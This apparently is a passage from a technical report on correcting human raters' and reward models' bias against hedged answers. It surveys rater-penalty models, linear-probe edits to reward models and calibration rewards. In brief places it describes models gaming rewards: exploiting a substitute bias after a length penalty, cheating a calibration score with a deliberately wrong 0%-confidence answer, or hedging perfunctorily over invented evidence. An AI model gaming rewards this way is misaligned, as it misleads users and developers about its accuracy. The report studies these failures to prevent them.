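More time per comparison would let raters check facts and would ease the time pressure that seems to raise need for closure. If the budget is fixed, it would also mean fewer labels, but this matters little in a large dataset. Cutting 100,000 labels to 50,000 raises the typical chance error in an even split by only 0.06 percentage points, so even a small reduction in a bias that raters share would be worth the lost labels. Raters would have to use the extra time, though, and those paid a fixed amount per comparison earn more by working faster.

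## Can training correct for raters' dislike of uncertainty?

Developers can still use labels they already have, even if those labels are biased. They can estimate how much each rater dislikes hedges and adjust for it, edit the reward model afterwards, or add a reward for confidence that turns out to be justified.

### A penalty for each rater

Psychologists often adjust for strict raters with the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to hate speech, using 50,070 comments rated by 11,143 people. The model estimates how hateful each comment is, how readily people agree with each question about it, and how severe each rater is, all on one log-odds scale. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that raters don't need to agree, as long as each interprets the questions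 consistently.

General severity cancels out when a rater compares two answers, so a model of preference labels needs a term for severity towards hedges in particular. Standard Rasch models lack one. As *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes, they usually assume that a rater is equally severe towards everything, which may be unrealistic. A version for preference labels could be

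$$\ln\frac{P_j(A \text{ preferred})}{P_j(B \text{ preferred})} = (\theta_A - \theta_B) - b_j\,(h_A - h_B), \qquad b_j = a + s z_j + u_j$$

Here θ is an answer's quality, and *h* is 1 if the answer contains a hedge and 0 if it doesn't. Rater *j*'s hedging penalty, $b_j$, is the sum of the average penalty *a*, the part that the rater's trait score predicts, and a personal deviation $u_j$.

When several raters judge the same pair, the difference in quality is the same for all of them, so their disagreements reflect differences in how much they penalize uncertainty. If the raters have also filled in a need-for-closure questionnaire, the developer can estimate *s*. Randomly assigning pairs to raters would also work, given enough labels.

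The developer can't determine *a* from either arrangement, because the raters would make the same choices if every hedged answer were 0.18 worse than in the model and every rater's penalty were 0.18 smaller. To separate quality from the penalty, the developer needs pairs of answers with the same content, such as "It's Nouakchott" and "I think it's Nouakchott", so that the quality terms cancel and only the penalty remains.

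Most raters will have judged few such pairs, so the model should pull each rater's estimate towards the average. The rater's own result gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + *V*), where τ² is the variance of true penalties between raters and *V* is the sampling variance of that rater's result. Suppose a rater chose the plain version in 14 of 20 pairs, which implies a penalty of 0.85. If τ is 0.5, as assumed earlier, and *V* is about 4/20, the weight is 0.56. With an average penalty of 0.18, the combined estimate is 0.55.

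If the developer doesn't know which raters are of which type, comparisons between two answers may not be enough. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that such comparisons can't reveal the mixture of hidden types in a pool of raters, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. InstructGPT's raters gave such rankings, which the researchers then split into pairs. Recording raters' trait scores would supply some of the missing information.

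### When most raters share the bias

Dawid-Skene, a method from 1979, corrects for unreliable raters without an answer key. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label videos of people's expressions, sets out the procedure:

1. Estimate the correct label for each item from everyone's answers.
2. Compare each rater with those estimates to get the rater's error rate.
3. Estimate the correct labels again, taking the error rates into account.
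4. Repeat the last two steps until a stopping rule applies.

Estimating each rater's error rates works well when raters make mistakes independently. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of whom were adversarial. With three labels per product, majority voting scored 81%, while Dawid-Skene, which estimates these error rates, scored 88%.

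The method fails when raters share a dislike of hedges. Suppose four of five raters always choose the unhedged version of an answer, while the fifth looks up the facts and chooses the hedged version when the answer is wrong. The first step labels the unhedged version as better every time. The second step then assigns the four careless raters an error rate of zero and marks the careful one as unreliable, and the third step gives the careful rater even less influence.

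Dawid-Skene assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is known. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested the consequences of this assumption with language models instead of people. Dawid-Skene can treat agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim is true, so its estimated upper limit on such agreement can fall below the measured rate.

A Rasch model can detect some faults that agreement scores miss. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, nine language models agreed closely on a question about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was .76), yet the Rasch model showed that they weren't using the answer options in the intended order. But a Rasch model can't detect a penalty for hedging that all raters share without pairs of responses with the same content, for the reason given above.

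### Juries and models of individual raters

Developers can also weight the labels differently without changing them. If 60% of labels come from raters above the population's median need for closure, giving each of those labels a weight of 0.83 and each of the others 1.25 makes the two groups count equally. This loses little information, since 100 weighted labels are about as informative as 96 unweighted ones. With a trait slope of 0.05, the benefit is also small, lowering the average penalty by about 0.008.

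Jury learning is a more flexible form of reweighting. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate the toxicity of any comment, using techniques from film recommendation systems. A user specifies a jury, such as six men and six women. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and combines the predictions into a verdict.

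When 18 moderators of online communities put together their own juries, the juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original dataset implied. The system changed its classification of 14% of comments as a result. Its predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model that made the same prediction for everyone.

A developer could use the same approach to choose a jury of raters who are low in need for closure, or who did well on seeded test pairs, without collecting new labels. The system can also search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict, which would show whether need for closure ever changes the result of a comparison. But a jury can only represent views that at least one rater in the dataset holds.

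Later methods give each rater a separate adjustment. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a line for each PRISM participant to predict that person's rating on a 100-point scale from a reward model's score, and pulled the lines of people with few ratings towards the average. This cut the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3. The method did slightly worse than one line for everyone when a person had given three ratings, but began to help at five. Of six demographic characteristics, only gender clearly predicted any part of the lines, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in their starting points.

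These adjustments can't remove a hedging penalty. Each line slopes upwards, with one marginal exception among 1,394 people, so if the reward model scores the plain version of an answer above the hedged one, the plain version stays ahead after adjustment. Conditioning on the rater helps with hedging only if the rater's identity can change how the model responds to a hedge, as $b_j$ allows in the formula above.

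Chen and colleagues trained a separate version of a language model to imitate each annotator. Their method treats the annotator's own judgement and explanation as the preferred response, and another person's valid response to the same item as the rejected one. The trained models' responses were closer to the intended annotator's than those of models that only saw examples in the prompt. But each of the two tasks had just four annotators, and a developer with thousands of raters would have too few labels from most of them to train a model for each.

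### Editing the reward model

Developers can correct a reward model's treatment of hedges without knowing anything about the raters. *One Bias After Another* did this for five reward models, four of them close to the best available at the time.

The researchers took questions with known answers and wrote each answer in two ways, as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". For each version, they recorded the numbers in the reward model's last layer, just before it calculates the reward. They averaged these numbers over the hedged answers and over the plain ones and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *p* that represents hedging, which researchers call a linear probe. For any new answer with last-layer numbers *h*, they then removed the part that lies along *p*:

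$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If *p* pointed north on a map, this would move every place to the same latitude without changing its east-west position. The reward model then calculates the reward from *h'*.

The table shows how often the named answer won, averaged over the five reward models and four sets of questions. The last two rows split the questions by whether the reward model could pick out the correct answer.

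| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wrong answer over the same answer stated plainly | 17% | 60% |
| Hedged correct answer over a plain wrong one | 44% | 66% |
| Plain correct answer over the same answer hedged, reward model right | 92% | 65% |
| Plain correct answer over the same answer hedged, reward model wrong | 81% | 40% |

Before the correction, the reward models were clearly biased against hedging. Their accuracy fell by 9 to 31 percentage points when the correct answer contained a hedge. After the correction, the effect ranged from a 2-point loss to a 4-point gain.

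The correction also carried over to other text. The researchers applied it to RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, and found 257 pairs where it changed the preferred answer. An AI judge rated the newly preferred answers as more uncertain than the ones they replaced, at 3.3 versus 2.4 on a ten-point scale.

Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%, although the weakest model lost about two points. In one reward model, the correction also shrank the average reward gap between good and bad answers from 20.2 to 5.2. The effect of a reward gap on later training depends on its size divided by β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A developer who kept the same β would therefore weaken the effect of nearly all that reward model's preferences, including those unrelated to hedging.

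The researchers didn't train a language model with the corrected rewards for hedging, so nobody knows how its wording would change. They also tested only one fairly strong hedge, and correcting for milder ones like "I think" or "probably" might require a different direction.

### How much of the penalty to remove

Removing every effect of hedging would give "I think it's Nouakchott" the same reward as "It's Nouakchott" even when the model is certain. Any small advantage that hedged answers tend to have, such as politeness or extra length, could then earn needless hedging a higher reward. The table above shows signs of this. After the correction, hedged versions of correct answers won 35% of the time even where the reward model could identify the right answer.

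How much a developer should subtract from the hedging penalty depends on how sure the model should be before it answers without hedging. In the earlier example where raters noticed half of all errors, the penalty was 0.18 on correct answers and −0.18 on wrong ones. The next table shows the effect of subtracting a fixed amount from both.

| Amount subtracted | Penalty on correct answers | Penalty on wrong answers | Plain wording scores better above |
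|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | −0.18 | 50% |
| 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.27 | 75% |
| 0.18 | 0 | −0.36 | Never |

A developer who wants a threshold of 75% should remove half the penalty for hedging on correct answers. Removing all of it would teach the model to hedge everything, because the model would still be rewarded for hedging on wrong answers but no longer penalized for hedging on correct ones.

Offsetting the penalty for hedging only works if the reward model can tell correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose it penalises hedging by 0.5 whether the answer is correct or wrong. If the developer subtracts 0.4 from the penalty, the model being trained does best by never hedging, and if the developer subtracts 0.6, it does best by always hedging. No fixed amount would make it hedge selectively.

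The probe did better than a fixed subtraction would in that case, because the corrected reward models favoured plain wording more often when they could identify the right answer. The same researchers tried a similar correction for stated confidence ("low", "medium" or "high") and found that it could also remove useful information. They measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred for an answer and whether the model was right about the question. Removing the whole direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model. For another, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, but removing only half of the direction left the correlation unchanged.

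PPO-M, Leng and colleagues' correction, addresses the problem more directly because it raises the reward for high confidence only on the better answers. Another method, from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change a reward model's errors, then reweights the pairs and retrains the model. A developer could use this to emphasise pairs in which raters correctly preferred a hedged answer, if the data contain enough of them.

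### Fixing one bias can worsen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, warn that removing one bias may lead a language model to exploit another. They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for long answers from its reward. The table compares results without the penalty and with the penalty at its highest setting, each averaged over four runs.

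| | No length penalty | Highest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty made the answers shorter, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on trivia. In the runs without the penalty, neither confidence nor trivia accuracy changed during training. Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalizing length discourages hedging, since hedges make answers longer. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the drop in trivia accuracy and the rise in confidence.

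This result comes from one small model and one kind of correction. Nobody has run the opposite experiment, in which the developer removes the penalty for hedging. Removing it could plausibly make answers longer. It might also let the model add a perfunctory "I think" to an argument full of invented evidence, as in one of Wen and colleagues' examples.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can guarantee that a correction worked, because training moves the model towards answers that the set may not contain. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out a shift from one bias to another. They advise developers to train briefly with the corrected reward, or at least to use it to pick the best of many answers, and then to measure the answers' length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as their accuracy.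 Two of them led the work on linear probes, and their advice applies to that method too. When they tested its length correction this way, the answers got worse for one of the five reward models.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can bypass raters' preferences when they can check the model's answers. They ask the model for an answer and a confidence figure, then score the figure with a proper scoring rule, under which the model scores best on average by reporting its actual confidence.

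The Brier score is a common example. If *q* is the stated confidence and *o* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model loses (*q* − *o*)² points. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **70%** | 0.09 | 0.49 | **0.21** |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

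The honest figure does best, and exaggerating by 20 points costs as much as understating by 20. This holds for any probability *p*, because the average loss can be rewritten as

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The model can't change the first term on the right by stating a different figure, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The error has to be squared. If the loss were the distance between *q* and *o*, a model with a 70% chance of being right would have an average loss of 0.42 by stating 70% and only 0.30 by stating 100%.

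A model rewarded only for calibration could cheat by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a correct answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

$$r = o - (q-o)^2$$

If the model honestly reports its chance *p* of being right, its average reward is *p*². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, and a deliberate error earns nothing. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

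Other proper scoring rules can reward the deliberate error more than the honest answer. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, the honest 60% answer would average −0.07, which is lower than the deliberate error would score.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They compared RLCR with ordinary training that rewards only correctness, and also tested the models on six other sets of questions.

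| | Before training | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same task (points) | 53 | 37 | 3 |
| AUC, same task | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, other tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, other tasks (points) | 40 | 46 | 21 |
| AUC, other tasks | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the task used for training, but accuracy was about one point lower. The model's stated confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, whereas PPO-M mostly lowered confidence on right and wrong answers alike. In a second experiment, on math, calibration error was 10 points with RLCR and 26 with ordinary training.

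Puri says in an MIT EECS article that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. In these results, it did so only on tasks the model wasn't trained on. On the training task, calibration error fell from 53 to 37 points, largely because the model got more answers right.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When the researchers only prompted the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error on the training task fell from 37 to 34 points. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary model was right, did nearly as well as RLCR on that task, with an error of 7 points, and slightly worse than RLCR on the others, with an error of 24.

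RLCR works only when the developer can mark answers right or wrong, which rules out most advice, summaries and creative work. Calibration on unfamiliar tasks was still 21 points off, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers. The reward also gives the model no reason to refuse, because even an answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward slightly above zero.

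This report is mainly concerned with whether a model's wording sounds overconfident. RLCR scores the confidence a model states as a number, and its reward doesn't depend on how the rest of the text is worded. A model could write "It's Nouakchott" with no hedge and add "55%" at the end without lowering its reward.

The developer could have software turn the number into words, but people read different amounts of doubt into the same phrase. Later preference-based training could also undo the improvement if its reward model favours high confidence.

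A proper scoring rule also doesn't correct for bias in the outcomes it uses. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses the Brier score to train AI judges to predict what share of raters would prefer an answer. If 60% of raters prefer an unhedged error to a hedged one, a perfectly calibrated judge predicts 60%, which reproduces the raters' bias.

### Choosing a correction

| Correction | Data it needs | What it can fix | What it leaves |
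|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the raters | Rater identities, trait scores, and pairs that differ only in a hedge | Differences between raters, and the average penalty | Errors that raters miss |
| Linear probe | Several hundred answers, each with and without a hedge | The reward model's penalty, whatever caused it | Hedges that don't match the chance of error |
| RLCR | Questions with an answer key | Stated confidence | Wording, and questions nobody can mark |

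Only a model of the raters can show whether their temperament is to blame, because only it estimates *s*. A developer who just wants a better calibrated model doesn't need to know this. The probe works equally well whether the penalty came from anxious raters, hurried raters or an AI judge, and RLCR doesn't use raters' preferences.

The choice of method also depends on whether a question has an answer key. Where one exists, RLCR is the strongest option because it ties confidence to whether the answer is correct. Developers could also build test pairs from such questions to check whether an edited reward model still scores plain wording higher on correct answers and hedged wording higher on wrong ones. A question such as whether to accept a job in another city has no key, so the developer has to rely on raters' judgement of how much doubt is reasonable.
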